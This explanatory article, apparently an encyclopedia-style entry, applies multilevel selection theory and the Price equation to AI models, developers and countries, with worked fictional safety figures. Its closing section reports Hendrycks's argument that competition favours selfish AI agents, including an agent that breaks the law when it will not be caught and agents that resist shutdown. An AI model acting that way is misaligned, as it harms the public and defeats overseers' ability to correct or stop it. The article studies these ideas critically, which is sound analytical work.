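# Conflicts between levels of selection in AI development

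## What it means for levels of selection to conflict

In evolutionary biology, selection occurs when some variants in a population leave more copies than others because of their traits. The units that vary and reproduce can be nested: genes inside organisms, organisms inside groups, groups inside a species. Biologists call each tier a level of selection, and two levels conflict when a trait that raises success at one lowers it at the other. The artificial intelligence (AI) industry is nested in a similar way. Models belong to developers such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, developers operate within countries, and countries share a world. A feature that helps a model win users can harm the company that sells it, and a company can outcompete its rivals in ways that harm its country.

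### The altruist's problem

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that a high standard of morality gives a person little or no advantage over others in the same tribe, but that a tribe with many highly moral people has an immense advantage over other tribes. Wilson and Wilson (2008), in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, treat this passage as the core of multilevel selection theory, the study of selection at several levels at once. They represent the total change in a population as the sum of two arrows, one for selection within groups and one for selection between groups, which often point in different directions.

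A trait can become less common within every group and still become more common in the population as a whole. Suppose that two groups hold 100 animals each, with 80 altruists in the first group and 20 in the second. Every animal leaves one offspring as a baseline. Each altruist adds 0.02 offspring to every member of its group, itself included, but gives up 0.2 offspring of its own to do so. A selfish animal then leaves 2.6 offspring and an altruist 2.4 in the first group, compared with 1.4 and 1.2 in the second. The altruists' share therefore falls from 80% to 78.7% in the first group and from 20% to 17.6% in the second. But the first group leaves 244 offspring and the second only 136, so altruists rise from 50% of the whole population to 56.8%.

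The gain is temporary if the two groups stay isolated, because altruists keep losing share within each group until they disappear from both. Altruism can persist only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups. Animals might disperse each generation and regroup with others like themselves, or groups with many altruists might replace groups that die out.

How much of this sorting a trait needs depends on how much it reduces its bearer's own reproduction. The altruist in the example loses 0.2 offspring by acting and gets 0.02 back, a net loss of 0.18. This is strong altruism, because the act lowers the actor's own absolute payoff. A weakly altruistic act raises the actor's payoff but raises its rivals' payoffs more. If the altruist in the example lost only 0.01 offspring by acting, it would have a net gain of 0.01, while each of its 99 neighbours would gain 0.02. Weak altruism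 can spread even when groups form at random, but strong altruism needs altruists to end up together more often than chance would produce. A developer that repairs a fault in its own models and publishes the repair may be weakly altruistic, since it benefits but its rivals benefit more, having spent nothing. A developer that delays a profitable release for extra tests and never recovers the revenue is strongly altruistic.

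### Muir's hens

The standard example comes from poultry breeding. Laying hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill one another, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried to breed out this behaviour. He housed the daughters of each cock together in a cage, then kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's results. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports on the programme, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a later review, gives the cage size as nine birds.

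Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement in place by the third. Annual output rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed, a measure that includes hens that died during the year. Much of that gain came from hens living longer, as average survival rose from 169 to 348 days in the year. The rate of lay among living hens also rose, from 52% to 68% per day. By the sixth generation, mortality among the selected hens was no higher than in an unselected line that Muir kept in one-bird cages, where it was 9.1%.

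The hens in that control line lived alone, so they cannot show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages over the same years. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison of three stocks kept in 12-bird cages with intact beaks: the cage-selected line, the unselected control, and a later sample of the commercial line from which both came. Commercial breeders had kept selecting that line for individual hens' output in single-bird cages. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the cage-selected hens, 54% of the controls and 89% of the commercial hens had died. The commercial hens laid the most eggs of the three stocks in single-bird cages, but fewer than the cage-selected hens in 12-bird cages.

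The three stocks ranked in roughly the same order on behaviour. In a companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) found that, in their home cages, hens from the cage-selected line committed the fewest aggressive acts and hens from the commercial line the most. In staged contests between pairs of birds, however, cage-selected hens did no better or worse than controls, and cage-selected males were more aggressive and dominant. Muir's selection had therefore produced hens that got along in a crowded cage, but not a line that was less aggressive in every setting.

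A gene can affect both a hen's own laying and that of her cage-mates. Breeders call the effect on cage-mates an indirect genetic effect, and it can't be observed when each hen is caged alone. The geneticist Bruce Griffing showed mathematically in the 1960s that if the genes that raise a hen's own output also tend to make her harm others, selection on individual output will make life in a shared cage steadily worse. Selection on whole cages takes both effects into account.

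A more dramatic version of the story circulates widely. The biologist David Sloan Wilson tells it in *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (ProSocial World, 2016), an interview with Muir. In his version, two breeding schemes were compared in nine-hen cages. One bred from the best layer in each cage and produced hens so violent that only three of nine survived, while the other bred from the best cages. Muir and colleagues instead describe a comparison with the commercial line, and Muir explains in the interview that breeders used single cages because they couldn't tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg. The commercial hens' ancestors were therefore not selected for bullying cage-mates. Their aggression grew as a side effect of testing each hen alone, which ignored her effect on other hens.

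A cleaner test of grouping came from quail. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) selected birds for body weight by the same method in two populations, and varied only whether the birds shared a cage with relatives or with random companions. Weight rose about ten times as fast in the family cages, and mortality was 6.6%, compared with 8.5% in the mixed cages. Relatives share genes, so a bird with genes for harming its cage-mates tended to be harmed by relatives that carried the same genes.

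Muir also recalled in the interview that a pig-breeding company had used group selection and seen welfare improve rapidly. New owners then discarded the lines because the pigs lost fights when farmers mixed them with ordinary stock.

### What selection requires

Nothing in this reasoning depends on hens, or even on genes. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection:

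- its members differ in some trait;
- members with different versions of the trait survive or reproduce at different rates;
- offspring resemble their parents in the trait, so that the difference in success carries over to the next generation.

Any population that meets these conditions can undergo selection, whether its members are cells, animals, groups or firms. People disagree about how well AI models and companies meet them, because models are deliberately designed.

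Applying the conditions to groups requires a definition of a group's success, or fitness. In 1988 the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two definitions, called MLS1 and MLS2. In MLS1 a group's fitness is the total output of its members, as in the example of the altruists, where the first group counted for more because its animals left 244 offspring. In MLS2 a group's fitness is the number of new groups it founds. The two measures can rank groups differently. An AI company with a billion users and no offshoots has high fitness under MLS1 and zero under MLS2, while a small laboratory whose staff leave to start five companies has low fitness under MLS1 and high fitness under MLS2.

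### A short history of group selection

Before the 1960s many biologists explained behaviour as being for the good of the group or the species without asking how such behaviour could evolve. V. C. Wynne-Edwards stated the idea most fully in 1962, proposing that animals gauge their own numbers and hold back from breeding before they exhaust their food. According to Wilson and Wilson, he knew that selection within groups would often work against such restraint, but he assumed that selection between groups would usually be stronger and did not check whether it was in particular cases.

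Criticism of group selection came quickly. In 1964 John Maynard Smith modelled mice living in haystacks. Aggressive mice displaced timid ones wherever the two met, but haystacks with only timid mice sent out more young. Timid mice lasted only under narrow conditions, with little movement between haystacks. George C. Williams followed in 1966 with *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. David Sloan Wilson's essay *Williams’ Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (ProSocial World, 2024) separates two claims in that book. Williams argued that a group-level adaptation requires selection between groups, and that selection within groups tends to undermine it. He also argued that selection between groups is almost always too weak to matter. Most biologists accepted both claims and explained apparent altruism in other ways, chiefly by kin selection (helping relatives who carry the same genes)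 and reciprocity.

In the early 1970s George Price derived an identity, the Price equation, that separates change within groups from change between them. W. D. Hamilton, who had founded the modern theory of kin selection, applied it to groups in 1975 and concluded that altruism spreads when its benefits fall disproportionately on other altruists, whether or not the altruists are related. On this view, kin selection and group selection are to a large extent two ways of describing the same process.

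Experiments reopened the question of how strong group selection can be. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade selected whole groups of flour beetles for larger or smaller populations, and the populations responded in both directions, while selection on individual beetles had no effect. From the 1990s, David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that biologists had dismissed group selection too broadly. Wilson's essay describes an experiment by his student Omar Eldakar, who put water striders, insects that skate on ponds, into groups of six males and six females. Aggressive males mated more than passive males in every mixed group, but groups of mostly passive males produced more young because the females could feed and lay eggs in peace. Selection within groups and selection between groups together kept both kinds of male in the population, although every group would have done best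 with only passive males.

The revival has not convinced everyone. When Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked kin selection theory in *Nature* in 2010, 137 biologists signed a reply defending it. There is also little evidence from outside the laboratory, and *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* describes the relative strength of selection on individuals and on their groups as largely unknown. Williams' claim about what group adaptations require has held up much better than his claim that selection between groups is negligible, but it is still unclear how often selection between groups prevails in nature.

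### The levels in AI development

One can ask Lewontin's questions about at least four levels of the AI industry. At each level, a unit's fitness is how much it contributes to the next period, which one can measure by revenue, number of successors or growth in use.

| Level | What varies | What the next period inherits | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model variant | Behaviour, such as how often a model refuses a request, flatters a user or makes things up | Weights, training data and methods that the developer reuses in a successor | How many people and businesses choose it, and whether the developer keeps it |
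| Developer | Testing before release, spending on safety research, willingness to delay | Staff, code, written policies and habits, some of which departing employees take to new companies | Revenue, investment and access to computing power |
| Country | Laws, regulators, subsidies and export rules | Statutes and institutions that outlast a government, and that other countries may copy | Economic growth, military strength and the ability to attract developers |
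| World | Nothing, since there is only one | Knowledge, institutions and accumulated damage | No competition with other worlds |

The idea of selection applies less closely to the levels lower in the table. A developer may release several variants of a model in a year and withdraw the unpopular ones, which is recognisably variation and selection. Countries seldom disappear or give rise to new ones, so selection among them works mostly through differences in economic growth and through imitation.

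Selection does not operate at the level of the world, because there is no population of rival worlds from which the careless ones could disappear. If Williams was right that an adaptation at any level needs selection at that level, competition among models, companies or countries gives no general reason to expect an outcome that is good for the world as a whole. Such an outcome can still come about, for example through a treaty or because what is profitable for a company also happens to be safe.

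Much of the discussion of conflict in AI concerns safety traits, measurable properties of a model or developer that lower expected harm. One example is the share of planned safety tests a company completes before release. The average of such a trait can change because some of a developer's models grow faster than its others (within-developer selection) or because some developers grow faster than others (between-developer selection). It can also change without selection when a developer retrains a model or rewrites a policy (transmission change).

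These levels can conflict in several ways. A developer that invests in safety supplies all the money and time itself, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. Users who reward a trait such as flattery can push models away from what their developer intended. A company can also grow in ways that leave its country or the world worse off.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the actor and is not reflected in the price the actor faces. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails, the developer collects the subscription fee and the victims bear the loss. A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person's use does not diminish. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models comes close, since every developer can use it, including those that contributed nothing to the research.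 In these terms, the altruist in a group of 100 privately supplies a public good, bearing the full cost and receiving a hundredth of the benefit.

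## Splitting a change in safety into within-developer and between-developer parts

A population's average can rise while the average inside every group falls, as happened with the altruists in two groups of 100 animals. The average safety of AI models can move in the same way. Suppose developers A and B each offer two models, and each model has a safety score between 0 and 1. The figures are fictional, and use is in millions of hours a month.

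| Model | Safety | Use at start | Use at end | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| B2 | 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |

Within each developer, use shifted towards the less safe model. A's average safety, weighted by use, fell from 0.8 to 0.786, and B's fell from 0.3 to 0.28. Yet the average across all use rose from 0.55 to 0.575, because A's total use grew by 40% and B's did not grow. The Price equation shows how much the shifts within developers and the difference in growth between them each contributed to the overall change.

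### Deriving the Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970 as a formula for gene frequencies and extended it to other kinds of change in 1972. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it by comparing a starting population with a later one and recording which members of the later population descend from which members of the earlier one. For AI models, the derivation needs these quantities:

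- i labels a model in the starting population.
- qᵢ is model i's share of all use at the start, which is 0.25 for each of the four models.
- zᵢ is its safety score.
- wᵢ is its fitness, measured here by the growth factor of its use.
- w̄ is average fitness, Σqᵢwᵢ, where Σ means adding up over all models. In the example it is 1.2.
- qᵢ′ is the share of use at the end that descends from model i. It equals qᵢwᵢ/w̄.
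- zᵢ′ is the average safety of whatever descends from model i, whether that is the same model or a successor, and Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ.

Under the last two definitions, a successor belongs to its predecessor's line by descent, whether or not it resembles the predecessor. If A replaced its 0.9 model with a successor that scored 0.7, people using the successor would still count towards A1's line.

Average safety is z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ at the start and z̄′ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ at the end, so the change is

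Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ

Subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ and adding it back leaves the total as it was, but sorts it into two sums:

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ

The sum with (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) contains only changes in market share, with every safety score held at its starting value. The sum with Δzᵢ contains only changes in the scores themselves. Substituting qᵢwᵢ/w̄ for qᵢ′ turns the market-share sum into Σqᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)zᵢ/w̄, which is the covariance of fitness and safety divided by average fitness. A covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive here if safer models tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. Multiplying through by w̄ gives the usual form of the Price equation:

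w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

E stands for an average over all use at the start. Cov(w, z) is the part due to selection, and E(wΔz) is the part due to transmission change. In the example, no model's score changed, so the transmission part is zero. The covariance is 0.03, and dividing it by 1.2 gives the observed rise of 0.025.

### Applying it to developers and then to their models

Nothing in the derivation requires i to be a model. It could equally be a developer, and Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, notes that Price himself produced a multilevel version. Let j label a developer, let Zⱼ be the average safety of its models weighted by use, and let Wⱼ be the growth factor of its total use. With developers as the units, the equation becomes

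w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ)

A developer's average safety can change either because people switch between its models or because the developer alters the models. To separate the two, one treats developer j's models as a population of their own and applies the equation again:

WⱼΔZⱼ = Covⱼ(w, z) + Eⱼ(wΔz)

Here Covⱼ and Eⱼ cover only developer j's models. Putting this expression in place of WⱼΔZⱼ gives three terms:

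w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Covⱼ(w, z)] + E(wΔz)

Cov(W, Z) is between-developer selection, E[Covⱼ(w, z)] is within-developer selection averaged over developers, and E(wΔz) is transmission change. The averages over developers weight each developer by its initial share of use. One could apply the equation a third time to group developers by country, and Frank points out that the process can continue through any number of levels.

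In the example, A grew by a factor of 1.4 and its models averaged 0.8 for safety, while B grew by a factor of 1.0 and its models averaged 0.3. A was therefore 0.2 above the average growth factor and 0.25 above average safety, and B was below both averages by the same amounts, so the between-developer covariance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Within each developer, the model that was 0.1 safer than the developer's average had a growth factor 0.2 below the developer's average, so the within-developer covariance is −0.02. Dividing both covariances by the average growth factor of 1.2 gives +0.0417 for between-developer selection and −0.0167 for within-developer selection, which add up to 0.025.

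The rise in average safety depends on A growing much faster than B. For two developers of equal starting size, the between-developer covariance is a quarter of the gap in growth factors multiplied by the gap in average safety. With a safety gap of 0.5, the covariance is one eighth of the growth gap, so a growth gap of 0.16 produces the 0.02 needed to cancel the fall in safety within the two developers. The actual growth gap is 0.4. If it dropped below 0.16 while the within-developer part stayed the same, average safety would fall, even if the safer developer still grew faster.

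### When a developer alters its models

Now suppose that A replaces both of its models with successors that score 0.1 lower, and that use changes exactly as before. A's models account for 140 of the 240 units of use at the end, so transmission change is −0.1 × 140/240, or −0.058. The total change becomes −0.033, and average safety ends at 0.517. A's policy change outweighs both kinds of selection. A cut of 0.043 would have been enough to cancel the gain from selection.

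E(wΔz) gives more weight to changes in models that grow. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a different split, in which fitness appears only in the selection part:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

In this version, selection is +0.017 and transmission change is −0.050, compared with +0.025 and −0.058 in the standard version. The total is the same. Frank regards the choice between versions as a matter of convenience. He gives the example of very sick animals that would pass on a distorted trait but never breed, so they affect E(Δz) but not E(wΔz). Similarly, if a developer strips the safeguards from a model and everyone then abandons it, the change affects E(Δz) but not anyone's later use.

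New companies need separate treatment because they have no ancestor in the starting population. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith extended the equation to cover them, and Frank gives a simplified version. If newcomers make up a fraction p of the later population, the ordinary change is multiplied by 1 − p. The newcomers add p times the difference between their average trait and the old population's starting average. Suppose A and B's scores stay the same, and a third developer enters with a model that scores 0.1 and ends with 10% of all use. The ordinary change contributes 0.9 × 0.025 and the newcomer contributes 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.55), so average safety falls by 0.0225. A company founded by another company's former staff could count as either a newcomer or a descendant, and the choice affects how much of the change counts as selection.

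### Beyond a single period

The calculation covers one interval, and projecting further requires future growth factors, which the equation does not supply. If the models in the example and their four growth factors never changed, A's 0.7 model would eventually take nearly all use, and average safety would approach 0.7. That is higher than the starting average of 0.55, but lower than the 0.8 that A's models averaged at the start. Selection between developers would have less and less effect as B's share shrank towards zero.

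Critics have called this a weakness, since standard population genetics models can follow a population through many generations. Frank replies that those models can do so only because they start with more assumptions, and that the Price equation would give the same results under the same assumptions.

*Natural selection at multiple scales* (Frank, 2025) uses such assumptions to predict how competitive individuals become. An individual with competitiveness x, in a group whose average is y, has fitness (x/y)(1 − y). It therefore gains by outcompeting its neighbours, but loses if its group is competitive, because such groups do badly against other groups. Selection settles at a competitiveness of 1 − r, where r is the fraction of all variation in the trait that lies between groups. If groups compete s times as often as individuals do, the result becomes (1 − r)/(1 − r + rs).

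In the two-developer example, 86% of the variance in safety lies between the developers. Setting r to 0.86 in Frank's formula gives a competitiveness of 0.14 if groups compete as often as individuals, but 0.62 if they compete a tenth as often. Large differences between groups may therefore have little effect if groups rarely replace one another. In AI, developers are replaced much less often than models. These numbers are not forecasts for AI companies, because Frank's model describes a trait evolving to equilibrium over many generations.

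### What an identity cannot explain

Every step of the derivation is a definition or a rearrangement, so the result holds for any population but does not identify what caused the change. The between-developer part is +0.0417 whether A outgrew B because businesses wanted safer models, because A had cheaper computing power, or because a contract made A's assistant the default on a popular phone.

*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* describes a 1973 letter to W. D. Hamilton in which Price, disappointed with his equation, complained that it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. The covariance in the equation equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. Selection on safety could therefore weaken because customers had stopped caring about it or because all models had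 become equally safe, and the covariance alone does not show which happened.

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has taken the criticism further. In 2012 he and three colleagues compared the Price equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's quip that the way to win is to score one more goal than the opponent, which is always true but gives no insight into how to win. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), van Veelen argues that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless, though he accepts that they have a clear interpretation for certain simple linear models.

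The two-developer example illustrates his point. The best-fitting line of growth against safety across all four models has a slope of +0.41. Multiplying this slope by the variance of safety, 0.0725, gives the correct covariance of 0.03. But a company that relied on the slope would expect a safer model to grow faster, even though the safer model grew more slowly within both developers. The line also explains only 16% of the variance in growth. *The Generalized Price Equation* addresses this problem with a family of equations, one for each statistical model that might have generated the data. All of them are identities, but each has a meaningful interpretation only if its statistical model is the right one, so choosing between them is an ordinary statistical problem.

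Defenders of the equation accept that it is an identity. Frank says he may have been the first to call it a mathematical tautology, by which he meant an equivalence between two ways of writing the same quantity. Analysis of variance, which splits a total variance into parts, is also such an equivalence, and statisticians find it useful. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, takes up the football comparison. A child learning the game needs to know that the aim is to outscore the other team, and the equation similarly defines selection without predicting its outcome. Gardner also denies that the equation assumes a straight-line relationship between trait and fitness. The slope of the fitted line multiplied by the trait's variance gives the correct amount of selection however badly the line fits.

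Gardner is right about the total, so the three terms can be used to calculate how much of last year's change in average safety came from shifts between companies, without a theory of why the companies grew. But van Veelen is right about the slope, so predicting what would happen if a developer made its models safer requires a causal model, which the Price equation is not. Jun Otsuka and Okasha have developed a causal reading of the equation, which, according to *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods for working out the effects of an intervention. Such a reading requires assumptions about which variables affect which, and the figures for safety and use do not contain them.

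### Contextual analysis

The between-developer part can be large even when a model's growth doesn't depend on which developer owns it. Suppose each of the four models grows according to its own safety alone, so that use goes from 50 each to 95, 75, 45 and 25, in the order of the table. Average safety rises by 0.121, of which the Price equation assigns 0.104 to between-developer selection and 0.017 to within-developer selection. Yet A outgrew B only because it owned the safer models, each of which would have grown by the same amount under any owner.

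Biologists have had the same difficulty with animals. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* warns that the Price method may mistake a by-product of selection on individuals for selection on groups. To avoid this, the study used both a male's own aggression and the average aggression in his local pool to explain his fitness, and counted group selection only where the average explained differences in fitness that his own aggression did not.

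This method is called contextual analysis, and Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth introduced it to evolutionary biology in 1987. It uses regression, a statistical technique for estimating how an outcome varies with one factor while others stay fixed. For AI models the equation is

wᵢ = a + b₁zᵢ + b₂Zᵢ + eᵢ

where zᵢ is the model's own safety, Zᵢ is the average safety of its developer's models, a is a constant and eᵢ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient b₁ compares models that have different safety scores but the same developer average. The coefficient b₂ compares models that have the same safety score but belong to developers with different averages.

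In the original example, the safer model within each developer is 0.2 higher in safety and 0.4 lower in growth factor, so b₁ = −2. The safer developer is 0.5 higher in average safety and 0.4 higher in growth, a slope of +0.8. This slope must equal b₁ + b₂, so b₂ = +2.8. With a = 0.76, the equation reproduces all four growth factors exactly.

If these coefficients described causes, raising one model's safety by 0.1 would directly lower its growth factor by 0.2. It would also raise the developer's average safety by 0.05, which would add 0.14 to the growth factors of both its models. Overall, the safer model's growth factor would fall by 0.06, while the other's would rise by 0.14. This would be strong altruism between models, although the developer as a whole would benefit. *Plant cooperation* interprets the method in a similar way: individual selection measures a trait's effect on its bearer,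 and group selection measures its effect on others.

Contextual analysis also divides the total differently. A model's own safety contributes −2 × 0.0725 to the covariance, and its developer's average safety contributes +2.8 × 0.0625, where 0.0625 is the variance between developers. After division by 1.2, these become −0.121 and +0.146. Their sum is again 0.025, but both parts are much larger in magnitude than the −0.0167 and +0.0417 of the Price equation. This is because A's models are safer than B's, and contextual analysis counts the disadvantage of that extra safety in the individual part.

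Contextual analysis has the opposite weakness. Suppose each developer has a fixed set of customers who switch only between its own models, and at both developers the safer model stays at 50 while the less safe one grows to 70. Neither developer outgrows the other, so between-developer selection is zero under the Price equation. Contextual analysis still gives a developer-average coefficient of +2, because a model grows faster when its developer's other model is safer and therefore a weaker competitor.

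| Case | Between-developer part | Within-developer part | Own-safety coefficient | Developer-average coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +0.042 | −0.017 | −2 | +2.8 |
| Growth depends only on a model's own safety | +0.104 | +0.017 | +2 | 0 |
| Both developers grow equally | 0 | −0.017 | −2 | +2 |

Okasha presents contextual analysis as an alternative to the Price equation. Frank considers this a false choice, since a regression for fitness can be substituted into the selection part of the equation. Gardner objects that contextual analysis does not measure group selection in the traditional sense, because it explains the fitness of individuals rather than of groups. According to *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, biologists have not agreed on which method best captures multilevel selection. That study uses the Price-style splits as descriptive statistics,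 which is also the safest use for them here. They can show how much of a change in safety came through the growth of safer companies, while contextual analysis is better for judging whether a model's developer affected the model's growth.

Contextual analysis is hard to apply to AI in practice. The exact fit in the example is weak evidence because it uses three coefficients to describe four models. Adding more models from the same two companies would help little, since the developer-average coefficient would still depend on a single comparison between A and B. Averages may also miss important traits of the company as a whole. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* used group traits taken from social networks instead of members' averages. A comparable trait for a developer might be whether its safety team can block a release.

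The coefficients may also change as the mix of models changes. Biologists disagree about how to handle a similar problem in Hamilton's rule, under which altruism spreads when its benefit to recipients, multiplied by their relatedness to the altruist, exceeds its cost. One version of the rule includes all interactions between individuals in the cost and benefit, so those values depend on how common altruists are. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, Van Veelen argues for keeping the interactions as separate terms. If one model's safety protected another's reputation only while rival models were unsafe, the +2.8 would shrink as the industry became safer, and a single fixed coefficient would not show why.

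### Harré's extension to firms with human and AI members

In *From Firms to Computation* (2025), Michael Harré, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, applies the multilevel equation to companies that employ both people and AI systems with some autonomy. The groups may be teams, departments or whole firms. The trait is performance, such as productivity or accuracy, and fitness is the ability to persist and gain influence. Harré suggests measuring a person's fitness by promotions, pay or control over budgets, and an AI system's by how often the firm deploys it and how much computing power it receives.

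He writes the change in average performance, multiplied by average fitness, as the sum of five terms:

- the covariance between groups' fitness and their average performance;
- the covariance between people's fitness and performance within groups;
- the same covariance for AI systems;
- the covariance between people's fitness and the performance of the AI systems they work with;
- the covariance between AI systems' fitness and the performance of the people who work with them.

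The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the rules communities use to manage shared resources such as fisheries. She identified eight features of arrangements that last, including clear boundaries, monitoring, a say in making the rules for those affected by them, and penalties that grow with repeated offences. Harré calls these features alignment operators because they can change which behaviour benefits members, and so bring the interests of members and group closer together.

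Harré illustrates the growing penalties with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. Two cooperators serve one year each in jail, and two defectors serve two years each. If only one player defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator serves three years. Harré then adds a penalty λk to a defector's sentence, where k is the number of times the player has defected and λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds one year, cooperating gives a shorter sentence than defecting, whatever the opponent does.

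Sets of rules also compete with one another in Harré's framework. A set spreads among organisations if the performance it produces, minus the cost of running it, is above average. Strict monitoring might therefore spread less than a cheaper rule even if it secured more cooperation. The mechanism is plausible, but Harré assumes that better-performing rules spread and does not estimate how strong this effect is.

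Harré's four case studies are illustrations and do not test the equation, since he measures no covariance in any of them. He compares the automatic limits on trading algorithms to Ostrom's graduated penalties. A scheduling system at Amazon left workers less than eight hours between shifts, and he attributes this failure to the people affected having no say. In the other two cases, the body that coordinates internet domain names and the lobster fisheries of Maine, people govern shared resources without AI members. He lists measuring the cross terms between people and AI systems as an open question.

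Harré is right to distinguish performance from fitness, since a capable team can lose its budget and a mediocre one can expand. But part of the difficulty is that the Price equation works only if a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members in the same units, and promotions can't be averaged with computing power. Harré's formulas also give every group equal weight, which is correct only for groups of equal size. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* instead weights each group by its share of the population. If A had started with three times B's use and their growth factors had stayed the same, the between-developer covariance in the earlier example would be 0.0375, but Harré's formula would still give 0.05.

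The five terms also don't always add up to the total change. Take a single firm with one person, whose fitness is 1.4 and performance 0.8, and one AI system, whose fitness is 1.0 and performance 0.4. Weighting by fitness raises average performance from 0.6 to 0.633. Yet all five of Harré's terms are zero, because there is no other firm to compare and neither member differs from the average of its own kind. Harré leaves out the difference between the average person and the average AI system. The two cross terms cannot replace it, since a member's contribution to the average depends on its own fitness and its own performance. The cross terms may still be worth measuring as correlations.

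The most serious omission is transmission change. Harré's equation contains only covariances, so it holds only if no person or AI system performs differently in the next period. Yet he describes AI systems that adapt within milliseconds, people who adapt over days or weeks, and rules that change over months or years. In the example where A cuts the safety of its successors, an equation without transmission change would give a rise of 0.025, when average safety fell by 0.033. Harré also describes Amazon's abandonment of its scheduling system as selection against bad rules. But a company that drops a policy and stays in business has changed by transmission, unless the policy also made it shrink relative to other companies.

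*Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies the Price equation to online communities and keeps a term for change without selection. It treats that change as random, but a developer that weakens a model's safeguards usually does so on purpose and with some idea of how its customers and rivals will respond.

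## Whether AI development counts as natural selection

When a developer deliberately weakens a model's safeguards, the process is more like animal breeding than natural selection. People who apply evolutionary theory to AI disagree about how much this difference matters. Most accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they dispute what sort of AI will result.

### The case that competition favours selfish AI

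Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and among armed forces may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) will probably be selfish.

He thinks AI easily meets Lewontin's conditions. Different customers will want different agents, and businesses will copy the ones that work. Even a model trained from scratch inherits the architectures and datasets that served earlier models well. His appendix adds a stricter requirement from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, that the trait must help cause the difference in success. The Price equation applies whether or not this requirement is met.

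Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI system is selfish in this sense if it puts a person out of work by taking over a task, or if it helps other AIs but not people. The definition is broad enough to cover both a bookkeeping program that replaces clerks and an agent that resists being switched off, so evidence that selection favours the bookkeeping program doesn't show that it favours agents that resist shutdown.

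His main example concerns the rules that companies give their agents. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when nobody will detect it. It will tend to earn more as a result, so other companies will copy it.

Altruism evolves in nature, but Hendrycks expects the mechanisms that produce it to fail between AIs and people. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour other AIs, which resemble one another far more than they resemble people. Selection between groups would help people only if mixed groups of people and AIs outcompeted groups of AIs alone, and it tends to make groups hostile to outsiders.

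On Hamilton's later view, altruists need not be related to those they help, which weakens the argument from kinship. AIs that help people could therefore spread without resembling people, as long as people give them more computing power and make more copies of them.

The groups in this part of Hendrycks's argument are not developers. Elsewhere, he describes competition between developers as the pressure that makes agents selfish. Unlike competition between Darwin's tribes, this competition does not offset selfishness within the group. In his account, competition at both levels favours selfishness, which conflicts with the interests of humanity as a whole.

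Hendrycks argues that AI development can count as natural selection even though people choose which AIs to build. He says their choice is often nominal, because a company that selects for safety at the expense of performance will lose to one that doesn't. He therefore drops the distinction between artificial and natural selection. He writes that selecting an AI to make it more competitive is "easily interpreted as natural selection", and on that view nearly all industrial AI development counts as natural selection.

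### Blind selection and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions are a minimal definition, which dog breeding also satisfies. The evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controls.

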